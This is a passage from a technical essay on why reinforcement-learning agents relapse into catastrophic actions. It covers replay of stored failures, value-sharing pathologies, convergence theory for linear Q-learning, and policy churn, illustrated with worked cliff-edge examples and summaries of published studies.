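One possible explanation is that once an update makes the catastrophic action the most probable one in some position, a deterministic agent will attempt it every time it is in that position, until another update makes a different action more probable. Because the blocker prevents the action from taking effect, the agent may be in nearly the same position on the next frame and try again. A sampling agent that gives the action a probability of 0.3 will choose something else 70% of the time. If this is right, the 0.079 figure includes bursts of repeated attempts, and there were fewer separate relapses than it suggests.

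Either way, the difference between 0.079 and 0 is hard to explain without changes in the network. The comparison slightly favours the frozen agent, because a frozen network keeps whatever policy it had when learning stopped. If the experimenters had frozen it during a relapse, the deterministic agent could have repeated the same mistake forever. The result of 0 suggests that they froze it while its policy was safe, as it was most of the time.

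The agent was A3C, an actor-critic that has no replay buffer and learns from its latest experience, so perpetual catastrophe is not confined to Q-learning. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that drifting Q-values cause the problem in DQN. The result fits the forgetting loop well, since the penalties stop when the attempts stop, but the experiment did not vary the data the agent learned from. An experiment that left learning switched on and kept feeding the agent old penalties would separate the effect of missing evidence from that of other harmful updates.

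The experimenters also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them once the human had finished. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games tested, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of them. In Space Invaders, the agent used a version of DQN, and the catastrophe was shooting its own defensive barriers. However, that agent clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, so the penalty could no longer outweigh everything it might gain, and some of its catastrophes may have earned more reward than the penalty took away.

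### Keeping failures in memory

If missing data cause the relapses, a program should be able to prevent them by keeping the fatal transitions and replaying them often. Putting one fatal transition in every batch of 32 would raise their share of the training data from 0.01%, as in the full-history example, to about 3%.

Lipton and colleagues tried methods of this kind and report that they could not improve on the ordinary DQN. They report this in one sentence, without figures, so we don't know how many failures they kept or how often they replayed them. I would still count this result against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation, in which the only problem is that fatal transitions are missing.

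One reason replaying stored failures might not work is that they mostly contain the fatal action. In Adventure Seeker, nearly every fall from the right-hand edge follows a move to the right. Replaying those falls lowers the estimate for moving right at the edge but provides no data on moving left. Because the two actions share weights, the estimate for moving left may fall as well. To choose correctly, the agent also needs stored examples of moving left to safety.

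Oversampling failures also makes them seem more likely than they are. The gold at the edge of the windy cliff was worth fetching whenever the chance of a fall was below one in eleven. If the true chance is 5% and the program replays each fall ten times as often as each success, falls will make up about 34% of the replayed outcomes, and the agent will stay at home. The standard correction, importance sampling, scales down the updates from oversampled transitions. But this also returns the failures to their original average influence, spread over many small updates instead of a few large ones.

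A program with limited storage must also decide which transitions to discard. Prioritised replay favours transitions with large prediction errors, on the assumption that the agent has most to learn from them. De Bruin and colleagues point out that if the same rule decides what to keep, the program may delete a transition once the agent predicts its outcome accurately, and can't recover it if the prediction later gets worse. For fatal states, this would recreate the forgetting loop inside the buffer, because the program would delete the fatal transitions once the agent had learned to predict them.

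Another method, reservoir sampling, gives every transition so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. On the pendulum, a reservoir of 10,000 transitions worked as well as keeping the whole history. But a reservoir tends to preserve proportions, so rare events remain rare in the buffer. If 1,000 of ten million transitions are fatal, a reservoir of 10,000 will contain one on average, and has about a 37% chance of containing none.

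Keeping more data can also impair learning. When the task was to position a steel ball with magnets, de Bruin and colleagues got better results from a small buffer of recent transitions than from the full history, even when they gave the full-history agent a much larger network. Liu (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, found that both too much and too little memory slow learning even in a very simple mathematical model. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) reports the same pattern in experiments. One compromise is to keep a small permanent store beside the ordinary buffer, as *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) proposes for agents that learn a series of tasks.

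*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a network to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over the next few steps. It keeps safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draws a fixed proportion of each training batch from each buffer. This is meant to prevent the problem Lipton and colleagues described, since falls become rare as the robot improves and the predictor could forget how the robot used to fail. In simulation, the complete system had fewer catastrophic failures than standard methods, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the second buffer.

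*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) gives more direct evidence on how to mix failures into training. Its dataset had 200,000 samples, a tenth of them collisions. A learner that used only the successes collided more often than one that also used collisions in a controlled way, with a sampling ratio of 0.015 when it updated its value estimates. Simply mixing successes and collisions gave the worst success and collision rates. This might help explain why Lipton and colleagues gained nothing from oversampling. However, the dataset was fixed, so the robot's safe behaviour could not push the collisions out of it.

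Most recent studies of forgetting don't measure rare failures in this way. The parking study tested its agents on 30 episodes at a time, and an agent that crashed in 1% of episodes would complete all 30 without a crash 74% of the time. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) comes closer, because it tracks forgetting and the cost of unsafe behaviour separately. Methods designed for safety had lower costs but forgot more than methods designed to prevent forgetting, including replay. Remembering old tasks better evidently didn't make agents safe. But a total cost combines accidents during early learning with later relapses, and only the relapses are relevant to perpetual catastrophe.

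Instead of storing old failures, a simulator can put the agent back into danger. *SEA-Nav* (2026) does this with a four-legged robot learning to move through cluttered spaces. After some collisions, the program returns the robot to its position and speed about two seconds earlier and lets it try again. The robot can then practise the escape with its current policy, which a stored collision does not allow. But only a new collision triggers a restart, so this practice will become rare as the robot improves. To guard against forgetting, the program would have to save some of those starting points and keep returning to them after the collisions had stopped.

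## Choosing actions by values that the current policy does not test

Agents can relapse because they have lost data, in which case replaying old failures makes sense, but they can also relapse when their values fit all of their current experience perfectly. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, traced this to a mismatch between learning values and using them. The agent fits its values to the states that its current policy visits, but chooses actions by comparing them with the values of states that the policy rarely or never visits. When states share weights, fitting the visited ones also changes the values of the others, which can be badly wrong without adding to the error that the agent is trying to reduce.

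Young and Sutton began with approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. To evaluate the policy, the program fits a value to each state, giving more weight to states that the policy visits more often. To improve it, the program looks one move ahead from each state and switches to the action with the highest reward plus estimated value. The program has a perfect model of the environment and fits its values to true returns instead of its own estimates, so its failures can't come from unlucky samples or from bootstrapping, which is part of the deadly triad.

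### Two paths with shared values

In the oscillating example, the agent starts at A and chooses once between going left, through B and then D, and going right, through C and then E. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting. The true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, so going right is better by 2 points, but the program stores one shared value for B and E and another for C and D.

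Suppose the agent goes left. It visits B and D, so the program correctly sets their values to 0 and 1. This also sets E to 0 and C to 1. Looking ahead from A, the program now sees 0 for B and 1 for C, so it switches to going right. There it learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3, which also raises B to 3. Now B looks better than C, so the agent goes left again.

The cycle never ends, even though each fit is perfect for the path the agent is taking. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, B and E share the value 3ρ, and C and D share the value 1 + ρ. Left therefore looks better when ρ is above one half and right looks better when it is below, so the agent comes to prefer whichever path it takes less often.

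Young and Sutton produced different failures by rearranging the rewards while keeping the right-hand path better by 2 points. With rewards of 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and −1 for E, the agent keeps whichever path it starts on. With 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, it always ends up going left, because B looks better than C after both a left-hand episode (0 to −1) and a right-hand one (3 to 2). The agent settles permanently on the worse of its two policies, even though the program could represent the better one and evaluate it without error.

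### A fatal version

These examples contain no deaths, but a small change to the oscillating one adds a fatal path. The change and the calculations based on it are not in Young and Sutton's paper. In the changed version, B is the edge of a cliff and has a value of −P, where P is the penalty for falling. D is worth 0, and C and E keep their values of 2 and 3. E could be a viewpoint that looks just like the cliff edge.

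| Path just taken | Shared value of B and E | Shared value of C and D | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (fatal) | −P | 0 | Right |
| Right (safe) | 3 | 2 | Left |

The agent takes the fatal path every second round, however large P is. A penalty of a million gives B a very low value after a fall, but one round of safe behaviour replaces that value with 3.

Exploration can break the cycle, though only by killing the agent from time to time. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, the shared value of B and E is 3ρ − (1 − ρ)P and that of C and D is 2ρ. The agent returns to the fatal path when the first is larger, which happens when

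P < ρ / (1 − ρ)

With epsilon at 0.1, an agent that prefers right still goes left in 5% of episodes, so ρ is 0.95 and the threshold is 19. With epsilon at 0.01, the threshold is 199, and it grows without limit as epsilon approaches zero. Above the threshold, the agent in this example goes on preferring the safe path only because continued accidental deaths keep the value of B low enough.

Suppose the penalty is 30 and someone lowers epsilon from 0.1 to 0.01 to reduce accidents. At 0.1, B and E share a value of 1.35 and C and D share a value of 1.9, so the agent prefers the safe path and dies in 5% of episodes. At 0.01, the values on the safe path become about 2.8 and 2.0 respectively, and the agent's greedy choices start taking it over the cliff.

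The timing of the penalty also matters. Suppose the agent passes through B unharmed and falls at D, so both states are worth −P. The penalty then lowers the value of C as much as the value of B. The shared values become 3ρ − (1 − ρ)P and 2ρ − (1 − ρ)P, so left looks better by ρ for any P. An agent with epsilon at 0.1 would die in 95% of episodes indefinitely. Delaying the penalty by one step thus changes repeated relapse into permanent collapse. Lipton and colleagues described these two patterns in different versions of their paper.

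### From the example to learning agents

An agent that learns from experience changes its values gradually, so the values might have time to adjust before the policy changes. To test this, Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods on their three original examples, 30 times each.

In the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching between the two paths. The actor-critics settled on choosing randomly between the paths, with probabilities that made the two values about equal. In the worst-case example, all three methods consistently ended up with the worse policy. Q-learning at first moved towards the better policy and then suddenly dropped it, which resembles the early success and later failure that Lipton and colleagues reported.

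DQNs were also trained with a replay buffer. Each state had its own interval on a line, and the agent saw a random point from that interval, so the program no longer forced any states to share a value. But roughly speaking, a network with two hidden units can divide the line into only three segments, so to get the values right along one path, it has to merge B with E or C with D.

With two units, the DQNs consistently oscillated in the first example. In the worst-case example, 23 of the 30 runs chose the inferior path and the other seven oscillated. In the example with two stable policies, every run eventually found the better policy, but Young and Sutton could not tell whether this reflected a general strength of DQN. With four units, the DQNs learned to perform well in all three examples, though very slowly in the worst-case example.

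This suggests that a large enough network can solve the problem if it has enough data. Young and Sutton note that Atari games typically take up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the networks that play them can take up more than 4,000. They argue that the problem still matters because future agents will have to act in worlds much larger than they can represent. Even a network with spare capacity may generalise wrongly, because training never fits the values perfectly.

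### Chattering and the borders between policies

Geoffrey Gordon had described a similar failure in 1996 and called it chattering. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) recount his example in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*. An agent chooses an upper or a lower path, passes through an intermediate state and collects 2 points on the upper path or 1 on the lower. The two intermediate states share one value. Gordon used SARSA, which updates towards the value of the next action the agent takes.

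The shared value approaches 2 if the agent mostly takes the upper path and 1 if it mostly takes the lower one. Either way, the estimates for both paths move towards the same number, so small fluctuations can decide which action is greedy. Gordon later proved that the weights in this kind of learning stay within a bounded region. His proof did not establish how good the policies in that region are, and Richard Sutton included this question in a 1999 list of open problems.

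Gopalan and Thoppe developed a general way to analyse such behaviour when values are linear in the weights and the agent explores epsilon-greedily. A finite problem has a finite number of greedy policies. They divide the space of possible weights into regions, so that the greedy policy is the same throughout each region. Inside the region for policy a, the average update to the weights θ has the direction

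b_a − A_a θ

The vector b_a and the matrix A_a depend on the rewards, the features that describe each state and action, and how often the agent visits them under that policy. In a stable region, the updates pull the weights towards a single point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call a landmark. If the landmark lies inside its own region, the weights can settle there. If it lies outside, the weights cross into another region before reaching it, the greedy policy changes, and the updates pull towards a different landmark.

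The direction of the updates jumps at each border, so the differential equations that theorists normally use to study learning can lack solutions there. For example, a weight that moves down at speed 1 when it is positive and up at speed 1 otherwise approaches 0 if its steps keep shrinking. But the corresponding differential equation has no solution that starts at 0, because the weight would have to move up from 0 and then immediately turn back. A differential inclusion allows every weighted average of the directions on either side of the border. Since 0 is an average of 1 and −1, the weight can stay at 0.

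If the updates on both sides of a border point towards it, the weights slide along the border until the updates from the two sides cancel. Gopalan and Thoppe call this end point a sliding mode attractor. The weights can converge there while the greedy policy keeps changing, because each small step can move them across the border.

The oscillating example has this structure. At the landmark for going left, B and E have a value of 0 and C and D have a value of 1, so the agent prefers right. At the landmark for going right, B and E have a value of 3 and C and D have a value of 2, so it prefers left. An agent that learns in small steps ends up near the border, where it takes each path half the time and both shared values are about 1.5.

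In the fatal version, by the same calculation, the two shared values are equal when ρ = P/(P + 1). In the long run, a purely greedy agent that learns in very small steps therefore takes the fatal path in one of every P + 1 episodes. Each fall lowers the value of B relative to C by about P times the step size, and each safe episode raises it by about one step size, so it takes about P safe episodes to undo one fall. An actor-critic that settled on the balancing mixture would die at the same average rate, but through random choice instead of repeated changes of policy.

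Keeping all the old data would not help by itself. If the agent fits the shared values to its entire history, it returns to the cliff whenever fewer than one in P + 1 of its past episodes ended in death. With a penalty of P = 1,000, it would die about once every 1,001 episodes for as long as it trained.

A larger step size α makes the deaths more frequent, because each safe episode then removes a fixed fraction of the error. After a fall, the agent has about ln(1 + αP) / −ln(1 − α) safe episodes before falling again. Young and Sutton used a step size of 0.05 in their experiments with shared values. The table compares this with a step size close to zero, again for an agent that does not explore.

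| Penalty | Safe episodes between deaths, step size 0.05 | Safe episodes between deaths, step size near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 35 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 211 | 1,000,000 |

At the larger step size, raising the penalty from 1,000 to a million less than triples the time between deaths. This result applies to the example, and in practice the effect of a penalty also depends on things like clipping.

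These figures are for an agent that learns state values and looks one move ahead. Without exploration, a Q-learner with separate entries for going left and right at A would behave differently, because its entry for going left would stay low until it went left again. With some exploration, it would occasionally update that entry towards the misleading value of B. If a neural network replaced the table, the estimate for going left could also drift upwards without a visit.

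### One start, three endings

Agents can fail in these ways even when they can represent the correct values exactly. Gopalan and Thoppe showed this with a problem that has two states, two actions and two weights. They built the exact optimal Q-function into the features, so the agent would have perfect values if its weights were 1 and 0. They ran a linear version of DQN three times from the same starting weights, which already gave an optimal greedy policy.

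One run converged to the optimal values, another settled on an inferior policy, and the third ended up switching between two inferior policies. These outcomes differed only by chance, which mattered more than it would in a normal DQN because the replay buffer held only ten transitions.

The differential inclusion explains all three outcomes. The landmarks for the optimal policy and one inferior policy lie inside their own regions, so the agent can settle at either. The regions of the other two policies share a border that contains a sliding mode attractor, where the agent can keep switching between those policies. One more balance point lies on another border, but it is unstable and random updates push the agent away.

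In another two-state problem, every run ends at the worst of the four possible policies. Gopalan and Thoppe's analysis also shows why tabular methods avoid these failures. The average updates still jump when the greedy policy changes, but because table entries share no weights, the largest error keeps shrinking both before and after each change, and the jumps do no lasting harm.

Their main theorem links the long-run behaviour of linear Q-learning and SARSA to the differential inclusion. For Q-learning, it applies only to runs in which the weights stay bounded, unless an extra assumption guarantees that they do. It also assumes that training data always match the current policy, whereas a real replay buffer contains data from older policies.

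Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, warn that averaging the directions at a border can introduce end points or cycles that the algorithm never reaches. A sliding point is therefore only a possible end point until someone checks it against the algorithm. Gopalan and Thoppe observed the predicted switching in a run, and in the fatal example the deaths follow directly from the step-by-step updates.

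### What it takes to guarantee convergence

Even when smoothed exploration keeps the weights of linear Q-learning bounded, the policy can keep changing. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) proved that, with such exploration, the average update is zero for at least one set of weights, but left open whether the agent converges to it. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that other smoothed policies would also keep the weights bounded.

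Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, showed that there can be more than one such end point, even under smoothed exploration and with the exact Q-function available. Their example has two states and two actions, and the agent tries to minimise costs. They ran it 500 times from a starting point chosen so that about half the runs would reach each solution. Based on their figures, the discounted cost from the first state is about 6.6 under the inferior policy and 2.9 under the best one.

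When the agent chose its actions completely at random during training, only the correct solution remained. This supports Young and Sutton's diagnosis, because random actions test the alternatives that a nearly greedy agent neglects. But random actions are not a general cure, because Mehta and Meyn also give a single-weight example in which a fixed random policy can leave the algorithm with no solution or make the weights diverge. They prove that with one weight and smoothed exploration, every run converges to some solution. With two weights, their results do not rule out the weights cycling forever.

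The amount of exploration can change the number of solutions. In *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, Lim and Lee (2025) studied a problem with one state, two actions and rewards of 0.5 and 0.48. Depending on epsilon, the problem has no solution, one solution or several. In another of their examples, raising epsilon above about 0.1 creates a solution with the optimal policy, but that solution is unstable, so Q-learning can't converge to it.

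Theorists can prove more if the mix of training data stays fixed while the policy changes. Under this assumption, Lim and Lee give a matrix condition that makes linear Q-learning converge to a unique solution, though the resulting policy may not be the best one. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives another condition. It models each step as multiplying the error by a matrix that depends on how the greedy choices change. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth rate per step that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1, the error shrinks no matter how the policy switches, and the average updates converge to a single solution.

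Lee and Lim assume that every state-action pair, including the fatal ones, has a positive share of the training data. In the fatal example, training on a fixed, equal mix of both paths would give B and E a value of 1.5 − P/2 and C and D a value of 1. The agent would then learn to go right for any penalty above 1 and would keep doing so. With one fatal episode in every 32, the same would happen for penalties above 31.

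Stored failures could supply this data without further deaths. But replaying failures did not help Lipton and colleagues' agents, so shared values of this simple kind can't fully explain the agents' relapses, unless the replayed failures were too few.

Oliviers and Vinnicombe studied optimistic policy iteration, in which the agent improves its policy before it has finished evaluating the old one. In their version, the agent stores its values in a table and uses each episode's complete return to update only the first state-action pair. They proved that the agent reaches the optimal values if it updates all the actions in each state equally often and the step sizes meet some conditions, even if it visits some states much more often than others.

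Equal updating matters even though the values in a table do not share weights. Oliviers and Vinnicombe report experiments in which the agent updated greedy actions much less often than others and could settle on suboptimal values. With equal updating, the average changes always lead to a better policy, and the proof shows that random noise can't prevent this forever. However, the agent must keep trying bad actions. At a cliff edge with two possible moves, half of the episodes that start there would begin with a step over the edge, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real cliff.

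### When a cycle includes a fatal policy

None of these theorems shows that a cycle must include a fatal policy. They describe where the weights can end up and don't distinguish a policy that kills the agent from one that earns slightly fewer points. In Gordon's example, the agent loses 1 point by taking the worse path. Sutton noted that chattering near a good policy can be completely satisfactory in practice.

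An agent cycles between a safe policy and a fatal one only if learning under each policy makes the other look better. Experience of the fatal policy usually does this, because a death lowers the value of the action that caused it. Safe experience must also raise the value of the fatal action above that of the safe one, which is a harder condition to meet. The fatal example meets it because the cliff edge shares its value with a viewpoint worth 3, while the safe alternative is worth 2. If the viewpoint were worth only 1, safe behaviour would raise the value of the cliff edge to 1 at most, and the agent would never choose to return.

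Whether a deep Q-network meets this condition depends on which states its weights link. The theorems about linear values can't settle this, and most of them also assume step sizes that shrink over time, while DQN normally trains with a fixed learning rate. The network in Adventure Seeker is large enough to give safe and fatal positions different values, but if it has little data from the edge, it could still generalize high values from safe positions to it. To test this, someone could train the network only on safe episodes and record whether its estimate for stepping over the edge rises above its estimate for turning back.

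## Policy churn: how often the preferred action changes

A deep Q-network can cycle between policies over thousands of updates, but its preferred actions also change from one update to the next. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, gave this rapid change its name. For two policies π and π′, they define the change in a state s as

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

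where the sum is over the actions a, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. A greedy policy gives one action a probability of 1 and all the others 0, so W is 1 if the greedy action has changed and 0 if it has not. The average of W over many states is then the share of states in which the agent now prefers a different action.

Suppose a network values braking at 4.5 and driving on at 4.31. If training on another stretch of road raises the value of driving on by 0.2, driving on becomes the greedy action and W for that state is 1.

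### A tenth of all states after one update

Schaul and colleagues trained two agents on 15 Atari games. DoubleDQN is a variant of DQN designed to reduce its overestimation of values. R2D2 uses a larger network with memory and learns from 192 copies of the game at once. After each update, they compared the network with its previous version on states from the replay buffer. On average, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states in DoubleDQN and 6% in R2D2. DoubleDQN trains on 32 transitions at a time and stores a million, so each update changed the greedy action in roughly 90,000 stored states on average.

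A typical DQN run has about ten million updates, enough for the preferred action in each state to change around a million times. Few people expected such frequent changes. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, and the answers ranged from one to a million.

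Churn was usually highest early in training, but it continued after the scores had levelled off. Late in training on Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update, although the policy was arguably optimal. Most of these changes must have been harmless. For example, it often doesn't matter where the paddle is while the ball is moving away.

R2D2's policies differed in 20% to 60% of states after 100 updates, not much more than after 20, which suggests that the preferred action keeps changing in some states and rarely changes in the rest. We therefore can't infer from an average churn rate how often fatal actions become greedy. The average is also calculated over states in the replay buffer, which will include few dangerous ones if the agent has been safe for a long time.

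### What causes churn

Schaul and colleagues looked for the cause of churn by removing possible causes one at a time. They trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames on five games, then froze a copy of it. The copy generated all further data while the original kept learning, so the learner's policy changes could no longer affect its data. Churn remained high. When they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with the actual returns from the frozen policy, churn stayed at a similar level. So neither shifting data nor moving targets can be the main cause.

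The network itself mattered much more. Freezing every layer except the last, which made the values linear in the remaining weights, sharply reduced churn. Letting more layers learn increased it again. In Catch, a toy game about catching a falling ball, function approximation was also the factor most closely associated with churn.

Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably requires both a network in which each update can affect every state and a noisy learning process. Small batches, high learning rates and random outcomes can all cause this noise. They doubt that the long-run cycles caused by limited networks explain churn, because deeper networks churned more. This complicates the case for using large networks to prevent relapses, since a larger network can give safe and fatal states different values, as in Young and Sutton's experiments, but may change its greedy actions more often.

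The result with fixed data also limits what forgetting can explain, because an agent can change its preferred actions even when its data stay the same. This fits the relapses that Wissmann and colleagues saw in Cart-Pole. But the fixed data came from one good policy and may have contained few serious mistakes, so the agent could still have forgotten what it had learned from older data.

### Trying other actions without random exploration

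Even without random actions, an agent still tries different actions while it is learning, because its greedy action keeps changing. DoubleDQN learned well in many of the games when epsilon was set to zero after an initial 2% of training with random exploration.

To check that churn was responsible for the exploration, the experimenters made the agent act with its target network, which changed only once every 7,500 updates. With epsilon also at zero, performance collapsed in most games. But the agent explored almost as well as usual when it acted with a copy of its network refreshed about every 1,000 updates, so it needed far less churn than it produced.

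Churn is not a reliable replacement for random exploration. With epsilon at zero, R2D2, which had no initial phase of random exploration, did worse in about half of the games. Churn also does not always last. In Pong, DoubleDQN's churn eventually died down once its performance had converged and epsilon was zero.

Trying actions also lets an agent correct its mistakes. If churn raises the estimated value of a bad action too far, the agent takes it, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. If the action is fatal, the agent has to die to make this correction. Earlier research found that a good agent can collapse if it keeps learning from another agent's data and so can't test its own errors. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may be part of the reason for this collapse.

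### How far a large action gap protects the agent

Churn may be a poor explanation for deaths, because it should mostly swap actions with similar values, and a fatal action usually has a much lower value than a safe one. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn might be a better way to explore than random actions when some actions are deadly.

The action gap is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions. If an update changes no value by more than L, it can change the greedy action only where the gap is at most 2L, because at worst one value falls by L while the other rises by L. Even unbiased noise makes action choice unstable when the gap is small (*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, 2026). Suppose the estimates for two actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation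 of 1. With a true gap of 1, the worse action has the higher estimate 24% of the time, and that falls to about once in 5,000 times with a gap of 5.

Schaul and colleagues tried Advantage Learning, which widens the gaps between the best action's value and the others by lowering the values of actions the network already ranks below the best. It reduced churn substantially, and the agent still learned well with epsilon at zero. They also looked at individual states in Catch over 1,000 runs. Long after the agents had learned to play perfectly, most of the remaining churn was in states where the choice of action made no difference, and changes to critical actions became increasingly rare.

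A large gap protects only the decision where it occurs, and the steps before a disaster may have small gaps. Q-learning assumes that the agent will act well afterwards, so one wrong move lowers the estimated return only slightly if the agent can still recover. In Adventure Seeker, with a discount factor of 0.99, the gap at position 0.99 is about 47 points. At 0.97 it is only two or three points, although one in 44 moves to the right from there ends in a fall. Churn could easily make an agent move right at 0.97, which would occasionally kill it. It would take much larger errors to make the agent move right at the very edge, as Lipton and colleagues' agents did when they moved right everywhere.

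In Cart-Pole, it may take several wrong pushes in a row to drop the pole. Policy churn is more likely than epsilon-greedy exploration to cause such a run. A random push usually lasts one step, and the next greedy action tends to undo it. A network update can change the preferred action in many similar states at once, and DoubleDQN makes four decisions between updates, so the same wrong push can be repeated.

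This protection also depends on the network representing the gap correctly, so a large true gap doesn't help if the network's current values don't reflect it. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) makes this condition explicit for a related method that learns the values of states. It defines one gap under the optimal values and another under the network's current values, and it needs a bound on the distance between the two sets of values to relate the gaps. If small gaps are rare under the current values, the loss from wrong choices shrinks faster than the errors that cause them.

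In the earlier two-weight model of a crossing, the true values of braking and driving at the pedestrian always differ by 4.5, but the estimated gap shrinks as the agent learns to value clear crossings more highly. Once that gap is down to 0.3, an update that happens to raise the estimate for driving at the pedestrian by 0.4 causes a relapse. Forgetting can slowly narrow the estimated gap until ordinary churn is enough to change which action the agent prefers. This would explain how small random changes could lead to a fatal action whose true value is far below that of the safe one.

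The Catch results don't rule this out, because a ball falls in every episode and even a good player probably keeps facing critical decisions. An agent that stays away from a cliff gets no practice with the decisions near it. But Schaul and colleagues found that, other things being equal, churn was higher in states that the agent updated more often. Values in rarely updated states may therefore drift more slowly than the average churn rate suggests.

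The Pong agent in *Trial without Error* provides some direct evidence that a large difference between actions' true values is not enough to keep a policy stable. The agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, although the penalty outweighed anything it could gain. At a probability of 0.3, it would attempt the action within three or four frames on average.

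However, this agent used A3C rather than Q-learning, so the result doesn't show that the gaps in a Q-network would shrink in the same way. The experimenters also report only the range of the probability, which might have changed gradually over many updates or jumped in one. Only a jump would be churn in the sense of Schaul and colleagues.

### How churn can feed on itself

Tang and Berseth (2024) argue in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* that churn can build up over successive updates. Training on one batch changes the values of states outside it, which can change the greedy actions in those states. These changes then distort the targets of later updates, causing further churn. In DoubleDQN, the current network selects the next action used in the target, so a change in its greedy action can affect the very next update.

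They derive how churn enters the next update but do not prove that it must grow. Whether it grows depends on things like the network, the data and the target network. They ran experiments with DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. When they compared networks up to 20 updates apart, the greedy action differed in more than 20% of states.

Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second batch of data. For a Q-network with weights θ, the program minimises

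L(θ) + λ · average of [Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ⁻)]²

L(θ) is the usual loss on the training batch, θ⁻ is the set of weights from one update earlier, and the average is over the second batch. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tang and Berseth set it to 50 for Breakout and 100 for the other MinAtar games.

CHAIN reduced churn and improved DoubleDQN's scores. It also helped PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each round of training. With networks four times wider, PPO's average return on Ant, a simulated walking task, was about 3,000 without CHAIN and 4,900 with it. PPO's churn also increased with network size, in line with Schaul and colleagues' results for deeper networks.

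CHAIN might not do much for fatal actions, because it draws the second batch from the replay buffer. If the buffer no longer holds fatal transitions, the penalty can't directly limit changes to their values. The penalty also compares the network only with its previous version, so it resists sudden jumps more than slow drift. If the estimated gap at the edge in Adventure Seeker shrank by 0.001 points per update, each change would be negligible, but the 47-point gap would disappear in 47,000 updates.

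One possible improvement is to draw part of the second batch from a permanent store of dangerous states and penalize differences between the network's action values in those states and those of an older, trusted copy. The penalty could cover every action in those states, including the safe ones missing from most records of failures. But it would also preserve any mistakes in the trusted copy.

### Later methods and the missing count of catastrophes

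*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) extends CHAIN to agents that learn a series of tasks. It studies loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. The researchers found that churn increased as plasticity declined, and that reducing churn improved average performance in most of their 24 test environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same problem by changing the network, combining a fixed pathway with one that learns. However, an agent that adapts more easily could still forget old dangers.

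*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) modifies PPO to keep its target policy fixed until the value estimates have settled. In a test with several connected rooms, churn in the values caused ordinary PPO to avoid a room on the best route. The modified agent changed its target policy only 40 times in 195 rounds and found the best route. The same approach might help with fatal actions if the agent's data still include them, but waiting can't correct the value of an action that is missing from the data.

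Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that few methods reduce variability between training runs or during learning. Their method makes actions more random where two value networks disagree. It cut the differences between separately trained policies by up to a factor of 100, but they did not test whether one agent keeps its safe behavior as it learns. That randomness could be dangerous near a cliff, because the networks might disagree most about the states the agent has seen least.

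*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) accepts that performance rises and falls and looks for a better way to choose among the policies an agent passes through. In its tests with an actor-critic algorithm, the usual choices, the last policy or the one that scored best in periodic tests, could be much worse than the best policy. The paper recommends separate validation tests within a fixed computing budget. This could give users a safer agent if the tests were designed to detect rare failures, but it would not prevent deaths during training.

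As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured churn and counted catastrophes in the same agent. The work on reducing churn reports scores or average returns, while *Trial without Error* and Lipton and colleagues counted catastrophes without measuring churn. Average returns are a poor substitute for catastrophe counts. If an agent earns 100 points in a normal episode and 50 in one where it dies, an increase in deaths from 1% to 2% of episodes lowers its average by half a point. Earning 1% more in normal episodes would more than offset that loss.

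Adventure Seeker would be a good place to measure both churn and falls. An experimenter could record the greedy action at positions between 0.95 and 1 after every update, count the falls, and repeat the test with CHAIN. If CHAIN greatly reduced churn at those positions but the agents fell just as often, churn would be an unlikely cause of the falls.

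## Rewards that rise up to the edge of a fatal state

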